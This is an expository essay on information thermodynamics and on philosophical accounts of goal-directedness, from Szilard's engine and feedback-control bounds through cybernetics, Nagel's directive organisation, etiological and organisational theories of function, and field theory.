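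Sagawa and Ueda (2011), in *Information Thermodynamics*, show that this solution works only for a symmetric memory, one whose possible records have the same free energy. Free energy is the energy available for work at constant temperature. With an asymmetric memory, either measurement or erasure can require arbitrarily little work, but the two together always require at least k_B T ln 2 of work per bit of mutual information between the record and the molecule's position.

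### How much work can a measurement buy?

Sagawa and Ueda (2007), in *Second Law of Thermodynamics with Discrete Quantum Feedback Control*, extended the analysis to other systems and to imperfect measurements. With a single heat bath, the work that someone can extract satisfies

W ≤ -ΔF + k_B T ln 2 × I

Here ΔF is the change in the system's free energy and I is the mutual information, in bits, that the measurement supplies. Without a measurement, the last term disappears and the ordinary second law remains. This bound is on work and Touchette and Lloyd's is on entropy, but both limit what a controller can gain from its measurements. The original proof made some restrictive assumptions about the feedback process. *Universal validity of the second law of information thermodynamics* (2023) shows how to avoid them.

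If the sensor in Szilard's engine is right nine times in ten, it supplies 0.53 bits. An operator who trusted it completely and moved the piston all the way would, one time in ten, be trying to compress the molecule into zero volume. The best strategy is to stop the piston when the indicated side fills 90% of the box. A correct reading then gains 0.59 k_B T of work, a wrong one loses 1.61 k_B T, and the average gain is 0.37 k_B T, which equals the bound of 0.53 × k_B T ln 2.

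Sagawa and Ueda's review describes a real engine of this kind. A 300-nanometre-wide particle jiggled in water under an electric field that acted like a spiral staircase. A camera checked its position every 40 milliseconds. Whenever thermal motion had carried the particle far enough up, a computer switched the field so that it could not easily slip back. When the computer reacted within about a millisecond, the particle climbed the stairs, gaining 0.062 k_B T more free energy per cycle than the work done on it. The measurements supplied 0.32 bits of information, which could yield at most 0.22 k_B T of free energy, so the efficiency was 28%. With delays longer than about 10 milliseconds, the particle moved down the stairs.

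These bounds give the value of a bit, but not how many bits a controller needs. Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues (2026) proved in *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control* that information must reach the controller's actions at least as fast as the system's entropy would start to rise if control stopped. Their simplest example is a bit that noise flips at a fixed rate in both directions. Holding it at 0 for 70% of the time takes at least 0.49 bits of information in the average time between flips, and holding it there for 99% of the time takes at least 6.5.

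The most efficient controller sometimes flips the bit when it is already correct. At the 70% target, it does so at 43% of the natural flip rate. If it only flipped 1s to 0s, each of its flips would reveal that the bit had been wrong, and the controller would need more information than the target requires.

Energy and information are separate requirements. If it is always 0 degrees outside, a heater that always adds 2 degrees per hour keeps the house at 20 without measuring anything, though it needs fuel all winter. Leighton and colleagues' bound allows this because cooling brings different indoor temperatures closer together, which lowers the entropy of the temperature. Changing weather adds uncertainty, and then keeping the house close to 20 degrees does require measurement.

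### Entropy relative to preferences

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, used the second law of thermodynamics to describe optimisation. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), he argues that an optimiser moves entropy out of the variables its goal depends on and into other variables. In his example, a switch determines whether the world is saved (1) or destroyed (0), and nobody knows which way it is set. An operation forces the switch to 1 and releases a photon of waste heat into space.

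The operation reduces the switch's entropy from 1 bit to zero, so the photon must carry away at least 1 bit. Any real operation also wastes some energy, so total physical entropy rises.

Yudkowsky instead measures an outcome by the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good. The logarithm of one over that share is the outcome's *negentropy* relative to the preference ordering, and more negentropy means less entropy. If the switch is at 1, half of its settings are at least as good, which gives 1 bit. If it is at 0, both settings are at least as good, which gives 0 bits. The average is therefore half a bit before the operation and 1 bit afterwards. The photon doesn't affect the result because the preference ordering doesn't depend on its state.

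Now suppose somebody wants the photon's variable to keep its original value as much as they want the switch at 1. Before the operation, the photon's variable is certain to be right and the switch is right half the time. Afterwards it is the other way round, so nothing has improved.

The second law limits how far one can narrow down an uncertain state, but it does not prevent one from exchanging a known bad state for a known good one. If the switch is known to be at 0, flipping it to 1 improves the outcome without removing any entropy from the switch. Yudkowsky therefore goes too far when he concludes that, if preferences did not separate the variables we care about from everything else, the second law would prevent us from ever optimising.

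Entropy of this kind also depends on whose preferences we use. For someone who wants the switch at 0, the same operation with the same photon makes things worse. Physics determines the minimum waste heat, but not how the states are ranked.

### Which information does a system need to survive?

Kolchinsky and Wolpert use continued existence as a standard that applies to any physical system. They define *semantic information* as the information a system has about its environment that is causally necessary for the system to continue existing. They measure existence, or *viability*, as the negative of the system's entropy. They then compare the system's normal future with one in which they have scrambled its correlations with the environment, and define the value of the information as the resulting loss of viability.

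Their main model has five locations in a row, with food placed at random at one of them. The agent starts in the middle knowing where the food is, moves towards it, and eats it when it gets within one step. If the agent goes five steps without eating, it dies. The model assigns death 100 bits of entropy because there are far more ways to be dead than alive.

The agent starts with log2 5 = 2.32 bits of information about the food's location. It can reach food in any of the three middle locations immediately, so it only needs to distinguish "far left", "near" and "far right", which have probabilities of 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5. The entropy of that distinction is 1.37 bits, and this is the semantic information. Scrambling the other 0.95 bits doesn't affect the agent's survival.

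If Kolchinsky and Wolpert scramble all the agent's information, it heads for a random location and misses the food roughly a quarter of the time. Its viability after five steps falls by about 22.1 bits, or 9.5 bits for each bit of information it had. In a second version, the agent moves away from where its information indicates the food is. It has the same 1.37 bits of semantic information, but their value is minus 13.7 bits because the agent would do better without them.

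A bit of information can be worth far more energy than the minimum it requires. Suppose a hamburger containing a million joules is in one of two places and there is time to visit only one. Knowing the right place requires at least 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, while guessing loses half a million joules on average.

The method separates some systems that an energy budget would group together. Moving rocks to other fields hardly changes how many survive the year. A hurricane needs a constant flow of energy, but moving it to another stretch of warm ocean under cool air hardly affects it over the next hour. A bird that has hidden food for the winter is more likely to die if it is moved to an unfamiliar forest, because it no longer knows where any food is.

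Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that the answer depends on how one chooses the system's boundary, the timescale, the starting probabilities and the measure of viability. They suggest choosing the first three to maximise semantic information, which might also reveal where the agents are. Low entropy is an imperfect measure of survival, since a human who turned into a rhinoceros would still have low entropy.

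Survival is also a narrow standard for goals. A thermostat with scrambled readings lets the house get cold, but the thermostat lasts just as long. Taken alone, it therefore has almost no semantic information about the temperature, even though its readings keep the house at 20 degrees. If the system is the whole house, with indoor temperature as part of its state, the same readings do count as semantic information.

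### Dissipation without a goal

A refrigerator, a hurricane and a living cell all export entropy, so exporting entropy cannot be what makes a system goal-directed. Heylighen restricts goals to far-from-equilibrium attractors, which excludes pendulums but still includes hurricanes and Bénard cells. Holding a state does not require constant dissipation either, since a spring can keep a door shut without any.

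Some researchers have tried to make dissipation itself the goal. Froese, Karelin and Ikegami, in *Making mind matter with irruption theory*, examine a proposed law of maximum entropy production, according to which systems take whichever available path produces entropy fastest. They object that an organism following this law would rush towards equilibrium with its surroundings and die, whereas living things often slow their use of energy and store it for later. The law also gives an organism the same goal as a Bénard cell, so it can't explain how their behaviour differs.

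Froese and colleagues suggest instead that having a goal makes an organism's internal dynamics less predictable and so speeds up entropy production. They call this speculative. It would be hard to test, because an animal's total entropy production also includes entropy from metabolism and every other process in its body.

A system can dissipate more energy while controlling its state less well. If a refrigerator's thermostat breaks and the compressor runs constantly, the refrigerator uses more electricity and exports more entropy, but it no longer holds the food at 4 degrees.

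## Can purpose be defined by behaviour alone?

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy plane would be by the time an anti-aircraft shell reached it. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, describes how this work led to one of the field's founding essays. In that essay, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) proposed to study animals and machines in the same way, by looking only at how an object and its surroundings affect each other. They deliberately left out the object's internal structure. If behaviour alone is enough to define purpose, an observer could find out whether 20 degrees is a heated house's goal without opening the thermostat.

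They divide behaviour in four steps:

- Behaviour is *active* if the object itself supplies the energy for it, and otherwise *passive*. A thrown stone is passive, and so is a soaring bird.
- Active behaviour is *purposeful* if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in time or space, to another object or event.
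- Purposeful behaviour is *teleological* if signals from the goal adjust it while it is happening. A frog's strike at a fly is purposeful but not teleological, because it is over before anything the frog sees could correct it.
- Teleological behaviour is *predictive* if the object heads for where its target will be. A cat runs ahead of a fleeing mouse, whereas an amoeba only follows whatever it is reacting to.

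The philosopher Christian Wolff coined the word "teleology" in 1728 for the study of the purposes of things, according to *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990). By the 1940s the term was in disrepute because of the old worry about backward causation. Rosenblueth and colleagues narrowed teleological behaviour to behaviour controlled by negative feedback, the error-correcting kind that a thermostat provides. This includes a torpedo that homes in on a ship, but not a clock, because its movement has no final condition, or a gun, because it works just as well when fired at random.

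The classification also suggested a hypothesis about the brain. A machine with badly damped feedback overshoots its target by more each time, like the house with a high gain and slow radiators. Patients with damage to the cerebellum (a region at the back of the brain) show the same pattern. When they lift a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth. Rosenblueth and colleagues proposed that the cerebellum's main function is to control this kind of feedback.

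The weak point of the definition is the phrase "may be interpreted". Rosenblueth and colleagues admitted that it was vague, but defended it by pointing out that people who lift a glass choose a purpose, not particular muscle movements. That defence doesn't help with a cooling house, which follows the same equation as proportional heating with the outdoor temperature as the target. The energy test doesn't clearly exclude the house either, since the house gives off heat that it had stored. The definition therefore excludes the house only because the observer is unwilling to interpret the outdoor temperature as a goal.

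### How the homeostat found its own wiring

Negative feedback works only if it is connected the right way round. Ashby, who proved the law of requisite variety, wanted to explain how an animal could find the right connections by itself. He used the term *essential variables* for quantities an animal must keep within limits to survive, such as body temperature and blood sugar.

In the 1940s Ashby built a machine, the homeostat, to demonstrate his answer. It had four units, each with a pivoted magnet whose position represented an essential variable. Each magnet controlled a current to all the units, so every magnet's movement affected the others. In each unit, a switch with 25 positions set the strength and direction of a current, using values Ashby took from a table of random numbers. If a magnet swung too far from the centre, its switch moved to the next position, and the switch kept moving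 until the magnet stayed within its limits. Together, the four switches had 25^4 = 390,625 possible settings.

Di Paolo (2006) describes this design as a double feedback. One loop runs between the system and its environment, and the other from the essential variables to the settings of the first loop. As Principia Cybernetica Web's *Homeostat* explains, the machine comes to rest only when it finds a behaviour that keeps the critical variable within limits. It could also cope with unplanned changes. When Ashby reversed some of its connections, or joined two magnets so that they had to move together, it searched until it found a new setting that worked.

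The same method could control the temperature of a house. Suppose a heating and cooling unit picks a gain at random between -1 and 1 whenever the temperature leaves the range from 15 to 25 degrees. With a negative gain, the unit cools a cold house and heats a hot one, as if it were wired backwards. With k = 0.1 per hour and 0 degrees outside, any gain above 0.3 keeps the house above 15 degrees. About a third of the settings therefore work, so the unit needs about three draws on average if it waits long enough between them. If an electrician then reverses the wires, the temperature leaves the range and the unit starts drawing again.

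The outer loop detects only that something has gone wrong, not how far or in which direction to correct it. A system can therefore reach a target without error-driven correction, although the setting that the search finds usually provides such correction. Battle's *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom* applies the same architecture to a robot whose goal is to stay within range of a light.

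### Sommerhoff's directive correlation

In *Analytical Biology* (1950), Gerd Sommerhoff gave a definition that covers the frog as well as the torpedo. It involves three times. At t0, an earlier event C takes one of several possible values. At t1, there is an action R and a circumstance E in the environment. At t2, a goal condition G either holds or doesn't. The action and the circumstance are *directively correlated* with respect to G if

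- each value c that C could have taken would have produced its own action R(c) and its own circumstance E(c);
- every matching pair R(c) and E(c) would have led to G;
- mismatched pairs, such as R(c) with E(c'), would not have led to G.

Suppose a plane flies past a gun in a straight line, and a shell takes 2 seconds to reach its path. If E is the plane's speed and R is how far ahead of the plane the gun aims, a hit requires R = 2E. The earlier event C is the plane's speed when a tracking device measures it. C affects the circumstance, because the plane keeps roughly the same speed until the gun fires, and it affects the action, because the tracker uses it to set the aim. For planes flying at 80, 100 and 120 metres per second, the gun aims 160, 200 and 240 metres ahead and hits all three. If it used the slowest plane's aim against the fastest, the shell would pass 80 metres behind.

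A gun that always aims 200 metres ahead also hits the plane flying at 100 metres per second, but its aim would have been the same for any other speed, so there is no directive correlation. Like the frog, the tracking gun gets no feedback once it has acted, and it misses if the pilot slows down after it fires. The wider the range of speeds the tracking gun can match, the stronger the correlation.

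In the heated house, C might be the opening of a window. This increases both the heat loss and, through the thermostat, the heating, so the temperature stays near 20 degrees.

The definition does not depend on desires, but somebody has to specify G before applying it. Ashby worked on directive correlation for several years, and the *Directive correlation (Sommerhoff)* page of his journal's index at ashby.info includes a 1961 entry on the concept's "need for goal".

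### Plasticity, persistence and independence

The British philosopher R. B. Braithwaite took a simpler approach in *Scientific Explanation* (1953). For a given system and goal, he defined the *variancy* as all the sets of outside conditions under which the system would reach the goal. A system is *plastic* if it can reach the goal under varied conditions. For the heated house and its furnace, the variancy includes any outdoor temperature from minus 20 to 20.

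Ernest Nagel, an American philosopher of science, combined plasticity with *persistence*, which means correcting for interference along the way. In *The Structure of Science* (1961), he considers a system in its goal state G and changes to one part that would take the system out of G if the other parts stayed the same. He calls the system *directively organised* if the other parts change in a way that keeps it in G or brings it back.

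The draughty house meets this definition if its heating has integral action. When the heating ignored the indoor temperature, the house cooled to 16.7 degrees. With integral action, the heating rises from 2 to 2.4 degrees per hour and the house returns to 20. At full power, the furnace can compensate for draughts that raise the heat-loss rate k to as much as 0.2 per hour. Nagel measures a system's degree of directive organisation by the range of changes it can compensate for.

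Requiring persistence excludes some processes that look purposeful. Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, recounts Nagel's example of the knee-jerk reflex. Something like a program controls the reflex, but the reflex doesn't adjust when an obstacle gets in its way.

Neither condition excludes a pendulum, which the American philosopher Richard Taylor discussed in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, his 1950 reply to Rosenblueth and colleagues. A pendulum with friction comes to rest at its lowest point from any starting angle, and returns there after a gust of wind moves it. A marble in a bowl also rolls to the bottom from any side. Nagel accepted that, without a further condition, the definition would cover almost every process that restores an equilibrium.

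Nagel added a condition, with roots in Sommerhoff's work, that the variables controlling the system must be *independent*. At any moment, the value of one must be compatible with any value of the others. Nagel's example is the Watt governor, in which spinning weights close a steam valve as an engine speeds up. If someone disconnects the governor, any engine speed can occur with any position of its arms. A marble in a bowl fails the condition because its position fixes the force that pushes it back.

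| Condition | Heated house with thermostat | Pendulum with friction | Marble in a bowl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplies its own energy | Yes, from fuel | No, the push supplies it | No, the push supplies it |
| Plastic | Yes, in a range of weather | Yes, from any starting angle | Yes, from anywhere inside the rim |
| Persistent | Yes, within the furnace's limits | Yes | Yes, unless it leaves the bowl |
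| Independent variables | Yes, apart from the thermostat's link | No, the angle fixes the restoring force | No, the position fixes the restoring force |

Bedau argues that no version of the independence condition reliably gives the result in the last row, though that result looks right. If the condition requires only that two independent variables affect the system, a pendulum on a rubber band passes, because the air temperature changes the band's length. If it requires two independent restoring forces, a steel pendulum above a magnet passes. Requiring the two forces to be coordinated excludes this pendulum, but it also excludes the system that keeps a mammal's blood at about 90% water, because the kidneys and muscles respond to the blood separately. If corrections must be independent of disturbances, a thermostat fails, because it works by matching its corrections to the disturbances.

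In 1977 Nagel therefore made an exception for any match that the system itself brings about. Bedau replies that the marble would then count as goal-directed again, because its restoring force also stops matching the push once someone breaks the bowl. Requiring an indirect connection between disturbance and correction doesn't help either, because one can always make a pendulum more complicated, for instance by letting the traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge control the temperature of its rubber band.

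Bedau's reply about the bowl overlooks a difference between the marble and the governor. After someone disconnects a governor, the steam valve can still take any position, so the correction remains a separate variable. Breaking a bowl removes the restoring force and leaves nothing to vary. This seems a good reason to treat the two cases differently.

Finding out whether a system is controlled by negative feedback from separate parts requires examining how it works inside. Imagine a steel marble on a flat table, with a camera that tracks it and electromagnets that push it exactly as the sides of a bowl would. After every nudge, it follows the same path as a marble in a real bowl. Only the marble on the table is under negative feedback from separate parts, but a definition based on movement alone has to classify the two together.

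The alternative is to accept that pendulums have goals. Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950), in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, counted a magnetic compass and a weighted roulette wheel as goal-directed. Tugby (2024), in *Teleology*, suggests that a ball in a bowl could count too, but to a much lower degree than a homing missile. This view is consistent, but it may not rank systems as intended. A marble in a very deep bowl recovers from almost any push, while a house with a weak furnace gets cold in freezing weather, so the marble could rank higher. Bedau also objects that a faulty system would count as aiming at whatever wrong state it keeps returning to. Bedau holds that goal-directed behaviour must benefit someone or something, which cannot be established by describing movements alone.

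### Can a goal be missing?

A homing torpedo fired into an empty sea receives no signals from a ship, so its behaviour isn't teleological by the 1943 definition, although the same torpedo would have chased a ship if there had been one. Taylor raised the problem of missing goals in a second reply in 1950. He thought purpose requires a desire for something and a belief about how to get it, and people can desire things that don't exist.

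The philosopher Israel Scheffler developed the objection from 1959 onwards. In one of his cases, a dog trapped in a cave paws at a door that never opens. The dog seems to be trying to get out, but nothing it actually does achieves that goal.

The objection has less force against goals that are states than against goals that are objects. A thermostat compares a reading with a setting, so it needs no signal from the goal state and can work in a house that has never been warm. But goals that a system never reaches are still a problem. For example, two houses might have thermostats set to 20 and 25 degrees, and furnaces that can warm them to at most 40 degrees above the outside temperature. On a night when it is minus 30 outside, both furnaces run continuously and both houses stay at 10 degrees. The temperature records and fuel bills for that night don't show that the goals differ.

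The best reply is to define goals by what a system would do in other circumstances. If it were 0 degrees outside, one house would be at 20 degrees and the other at 25. If the door opened, the dog would leave, and if a ship came near, the torpedo would turn towards it. Sommerhoff's definition already has this form, since it refers to values that C could have taken. This definition no longer relies only on behaviour that actually occurs, but an observer can still test such claims without looking inside the system.

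In *The property of goal-directedness*, Tugby (2024) compares the remaining difficulties with those of defining fragility as "would break if struck". Suppose a cat is waiting at a mousehole, but if a mouse appeared, the cat's owner would offer it salmon and it would lose interest in the mouse. The cat is after a mouse, yet it is false that it would catch one if one appeared. The same problem can arise with a thermostat. If it is set to 20 degrees when it is minus 30 outside, but a timer turns it down to 17 whenever the weather is mild enough for the room to reach 20, no change in the weather will reveal the original setting.

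The philosopher David Lewis repaired the definition of fragility by holding the object's relevant internal properties fixed while imagining the test. For the thermostat, that means asking what would happen if the weather improved and the setting stayed at 20. This gives the right answer, but only by referring to the thermostat's internal setting.

Lewis's remedy does not help with a bird of prey that always misses slightly and wounds its prey without killing it. By the counterfactual test, the bird's goal is to wound. Similarly, the test implies that the proportional heater, which is set to 20 degrees but settles at 18, has a goal of 18 degrees. One could instead define the goal as the point at which correction would stop. The heating falls to zero only at 20 degrees, and the bird might stop attacking only once its prey was dead.

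Tugby also considers adding "if no obstacle prevented it" to the definition. If an obstacle is anything that stops the system reaching its goal, the addition is trivial. An engineer can avoid this for a thermostat by listing the conditions in physical terms, such as a working furnace, a fixed setting and a range of weather. Nobody can yet write such a list for a dog. The missing-goal objection therefore defeats the requirement that signals come from the goal, but the counterfactual approach remains workable for simple machines and unproven for animals.

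### When several goals fit the same behaviour

Scheffler's other objection is harder to answer. The cat crouching by the hole would chase a mouse if one came out, but it would also go to a bowl of cream if someone put one down. The counterfactual test therefore seems to make cream a goal of its crouching too.

Directive correlation can separate the two goals in Scheffler's example, getting the mouse and getting the cream. A mouse living in the wall leaves a scent at its hole, which leads the cat to crouch there, and the mouse is also likely to come out there. If the mouse used a different hole, the cat would probably wait at that one. Moving the cream from the fridge to the pantry would not change where the cat waits. The position of the mouse, not the cream, therefore explains the crouching, which gives a reasonable answer to Scheffler's example.

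The problem returns when two possible goals are achieved together in every case the system normally encounters. When the tracking gun hits a plane, it also makes a loud noise beside the plane. In most houses, a thermostat that keeps the room at 20 degrees also keeps its own sensor at 20. The candle under the thermostat made the two temperatures differ, and the heating turned out to control the sensor's reading rather than the room's temperature.

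Behavioural tests tend to identify a system's goal as whatever its sensor detects most directly. Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mistakes in action* that markers for goals, rather than the goals themselves, start and stop actions. If a frog snaps at any small dark moving object, behavioural tests will identify its goal as small dark moving objects instead of flies. A torpedo that follows a noisy decoy will count as having reached its goal, because the tests will identify that goal as a source of noise. Defining goals by behaviour therefore makes it hard to say that the frog or the torpedo has made a mistake.

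One response is to look for the goal inside the system. *Teleology* describes a proposal by the philosopher Fred Adams that a goal-directed system must contain a representation of its goal, such as the position of a thermostat's dial. Critics object that a thermostat doesn't literally represent anything. Adams's supporters could reply that "representation" here means only the setting that the device compares with its readings. This setting would distinguish the house set to 20 degrees from the one set to 25, even when both are stuck at 10. But it would not show whether the goal is a room at 20 degrees or a sensor at 20 degrees, because the dial would be in the same position either way.

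Rosenblueth and Wiener were wary of defining a machine's purpose by what people wanted from it, such as the warm room that a thermostat's installers presumably wanted. Their reason was that a weapon might persistently pursue victims whom its designer never meant it to kill.

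## What besides behaviour could make a state a system's own goal?

A thermostat keeps a house at 20 degrees because somebody set its dial to 20. If the owner turns the dial down to 17, the thermostat keeps the house at 17 just as well. So the target seems to belong to the owner, with the thermostat only carrying it out.

Mossio and Bich (2014), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, extend this complaint to cybernetics in general. Cyberneticians define a goal as the range within which a mechanism keeps some variable. This definition applies equally whether a designer chose the range, as with a thermostat, or the system would stop existing outside it, as with an animal's body temperature. Mossio and Bich trace the distinction to Immanuel Kant, who held that artefacts get their purposes from designers and users while organisms have purposes of their own. A knife, for example,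 is made to cut things rather than to keep itself in existence.

Philosophers have proposed that a goal is a system's own because of the system's history, the way it maintains itself, or its surroundings. Three cases help to compare these answers: a thermostat, a bacterium that swims towards sugar, and an exact copy of that bacterium that came together by chance. The copy is a useful test because it behaves just like the original.

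### Why is the thing there?

A heart pumps blood and also makes a throbbing sound, but only pumping is its function. According to *etiological* accounts (from the Greek word for cause), this is because pumping explains why hearts exist. *Function and Teleology* gives the similar example of windscreen wipers, which are on a car because they clear water from the glass. The American philosopher Larry Wright formulated the idea in 1973: the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there.

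This formula counts too many effects as functions. In a counterexample by Christopher Boorse, a laboratory hose springs a leak, and the escaping gas knocks out the scientist who comes to mend it. The leak is still there because it releases gas, so Wright's formula makes releasing gas its function. The philosopher Ruth Millikan avoids the problem by tying functions to copying. A heart is copied, through genes, from earlier hearts, which helped their owners to leave descendants by pumping blood, whereas the leak is not copied from earlier leaks. Buller gives a standard version of the resulting formula, in which a trait has the function of producing an effect if, at some point in evolution, selection favoured the trait over alternatives because it had produced that effect.

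Functions of this kind allow for failure, because they depend on what earlier copies did. Most sperm never reach an egg, but reaching one is still their function. On this account, the bird of prey that always wounds its prey and never kills it still has the goal of killing, because its ancestors lived on animals they had killed.

We can go from the functions of parts to the goals of whole systems by saying that a state is a system's goal if the mechanisms that steer the system there exist because they, or their predecessors, steered systems there. On this definition, the bacterium has the goal of reaching sugar. The thermostat has a goal too, since it is on the wall because devices like it keep rooms at a chosen temperature. The definition also settles the case of the candle under the thermostat. People install thermostats to warm rooms, not sensors, so a thermostat that lets the room cool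 to 17 degrees has failed.

But natural selection gave the bacterium its function much as people gave the thermostat its function. These histories explain how both can fail, but not why the bacterium's goal is more its own. Mossio and Bich add that selection can only work on organisms that already survive and reproduce, so an account based on selection presupposes the ability that makes organisms look purposeful.

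The chance copy is a harder problem. In the best-known version, lightning strikes a swamp and happens to assemble a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of the philosopher Donald Davidson. This "Swampman" has no ancestors, so none of its parts has a function. The case matters most for teleosemantics, the view that what a thought is about depends partly on such functions, because the view implies that Swampman has no thoughts about anything. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* mentions an informal survey of philosophers in which this was the most important reason for not adopting the view.

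The chance bacterium swims to sugar and divides, but by Buller's formula it does neither for a purpose. If its descendants were all identical, selection would have no variants to act on, and they would never acquire functions however long the line lasted. Buller prefers a weaker version, which requires only that the trait helped an organism's ancestors to reproduce. By that version, the chance bacterium has no goals but its daughter cells do, even though they behave the same way it does.

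Millikan can accept this result. Her definition is theoretical, like the chemist's definition of water as H2O, and isn't meant to capture the ordinary use of the word "function". A liquid that looked and tasted like water but had a different formula would not be water. The comparison is only partly fair, because a chemist can tell the two liquids apart in the laboratory, whereas no test on the two bacteria could show which one had goals. If goals are to explain what a system will do next, they must depend on something present in the system now.

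### Parts that rebuild one another

*An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* (Mossio, Saborido and Moreno, 2009) bases functions on how a living system is currently organised. The account relies on a property that later work calls *closure of constraints*.

A constraint is something that shapes a process without being used up in it. Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, give the example of a sloping surface, which guides an object sliding down it. El-Hani, Coutinho and Leite (2025), in *Closure of Constraints and the Individuation of Causal Systems in Biology*, set out two conditions. Over the time that the process takes,

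- the process does not alter the properties that give the constraint its effect;
- the process runs differently with the constraint than without it.

An enzyme meets both conditions because it speeds up a reaction and is unchanged by it. Over longer periods, enzymes break down and the cell has to replace them. One constraint *depends* on another if repairing or replacing the first requires the action of the second. A set of constraints is *closed* if each member depends on at least one other member and has at least one other member that depends on it.

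In a cell, for example, ribosomes build proteins, and an enzyme called RNA polymerase copies genes from DNA into RNA. RNA polymerase is a protein, so ribosomes build it. Ribosomes consist largely of RNA, which RNA polymerase makes. Each stays intact while it works, but neither can be replaced without the other. If bacteria stopped making both but somehow kept dividing, each cell would have about a thousandth of the original stock after ten divisions. A glass flask holding the bacteria also constrains them, but they don't repair it, so it is outside the closed set.

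In such a system, each part's activity helps keep that part in existence. Mossio and Bich therefore identify the system's goal with the conditions it needs to exist. This involves no backward causation, because earlier enzymes built the ribosomes at work now, and these ribosomes will help build later enzymes.

Not every loop is closed in this sense. Clouds produce rain, rain feeds rivers and lakes, and lakes evaporate into clouds. Some philosophers have concluded that the water cycle has a purpose. Mossio and Bich reply that the cycle only turns water from one form into another. It is constrained by the slope of the land, which it doesn't produce. Rivers do carve their beds, but water would still circulate if they didn't.

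The thermostat fails for a similar reason. It constrains the flow of heat, but the heat doesn't build thermostats. *Every body's gotta eat* (Nave, 2022) gives a harder case. The control centre of Britain's electricity network keeps the grid at 400 kilovolts, and it runs on electricity itself. If it failed, it would stop once its backup generators ran out, but its wires and transistors would remain, and it could start again when the power returned. A bacterium without energy, by contrast, falls apart because its enzymes and membrane are unstable and need constant rebuilding. Nave calls this condition *precariousness* and argues that only precarious systems with closed constraints have their own existence as a goal.

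The contrast is less sharp than Nave suggests. Some bacteria form spores that survive for years with almost no metabolism, and a heated house is slightly precarious, since its pipes burst if it gets cold enough. The remaining difference is repair. A revived spore rebuilds its own parts, whereas heating can only prevent frost damage, and a plumber has to mend burst pipes.

The chance copy passes this test, because it has the same ribosomes and enzymes as the original. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) add in *A Matter of Time* that constraints act, decay and get replaced at different speeds, so a system can achieve closure only over time. The copy would presumably need to live long enough to replace some of its parts, but it would not need ancestors.

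### Failure, and goals other than survival

Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, argue that a part's function is what the other parts need from it. The liver and lungs still need blood at a particular rate when the heart is weak, and that rate is a standard the heart can fail to meet. This is their answer to the objection that, if functions depend on what parts do now, a heart that stops pumping loses its function instead of failing at it.

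Survival is hard to accept as the source of every goal. A Pacific salmon swims upriver to spawn and then dies, so spawning doesn't help it survive. Treating the line of salmon as the thing that maintains itself could account for this, but it would bring the account closer to one based on history. People also pursue many things that don't affect whether they survive.

Barandiaran and Rama deal with some of these cases by applying closure to behaviour. A habit strengthens the nerves and muscles that produce it, much as a river deepens the bed that guides it. One habit alone is more like a parasite than a subject with goals, but a web of habits that support one another can have conditions for its own survival. Within such a web, a goal is a temporary attractor that organises more basic movements. Barandiaran and Rama require goal-directed behaviour to

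- start in a way that marks it as an action towards the goal;
- adjust to disturbances, or switch to another strategy;
- end because the goal has been reached or the system gives it up, or else persist in a way that remains sensitive to the goal.

They illustrate this with a well-known error in infants. After finding a toy under one cloth several times, a baby watches someone hide it under a second cloth and still reaches for the first. The baby meets the requirements, and the mistake comes from poor coordination between its goals and its patterns of reaching. An observer can therefore identify the mistake without knowing how reaching evolved.

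A thermostat also starts, adjusts and stops heating, but it doesn't qualify because its switching isn't part of a web of activities that keeps itself going. The verdict therefore still depends on closure, whose scope is disputed. García-Valdecasas (2021) objects that some non-living chemical reactions produce the catalysts that speed them up. These reactions fit the definition of *autopoiesis*, or self-production, from an earlier theory by the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, but they don't seem to have goals. Maturana and Varela would have agreed that the reactions have no goals, because they denied that any self-producing system has them, including organisms.

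One response, in CLEA's *The Origins of Goal-Directedness*, is to count a self-producing network as goal-directed only if it also recovers from a wide range of perturbations. The text summarises a Brussels research project that simulates networks of reactions, adds or removes ingredients, and records which networks survive. A Bénard cell does not qualify because a small drop in the temperature difference can destroy it. But the added requirement depends on the size of the basin of attraction, which a definition based on behaviour could already measure.

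### What directs it from outside?

The biologist Daniel McShea looks for the source of goals outside the system. In *Upper-directed systems* (2012), he writes about organisms seeking food, thermostats and torpedoes, and says that in each of these cases, something moves within a larger structure that contains it. In the later version, *field theory*, this structure is called a field.

Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, use the theory to explain Nagel's two properties, persistence (recovering after a deviation) and plasticity (reaching the goal from many starting points). Sugar spreading through water forms a gradient around the bacterium. If a current carries the bacterium off course, the gradient at its new position still rises towards the sugar. The same is true wherever the bacterium starts. The field that guides the bacterium already exists everywhere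 it might go, so a future state doesn't have to pull the bacterium towards itself.

Dung beetles provide experimental support. A beetle that has rolled a ball needs to get away from the dung pile before another beetle steals the ball. Beetles that could see the Milky Way walked in straight lines, while beetles with small shields blocking their view of the sky lost their way. Studying only the beetle's brain would not have revealed what guided it. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) accepts that the beetle also needs its eyes, nerves and muscles.

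A field can be inside an organism as long as it is outside the part it directs. In experiments by the biologist Michael Levin, flatworms with their heads and tails cut off grew a head at each end after an electrical treatment. When Levin cut them again, they grew two heads again, though their genes had not changed. Babcock and McShea conclude that an electrical field across the body directs the cells. They also count mosquitoes as a field for caribou. Alaska's Arctic mosquitoes can take 300 millilitres of blood a day from one caribou, so herds move to where there are fewer of them.

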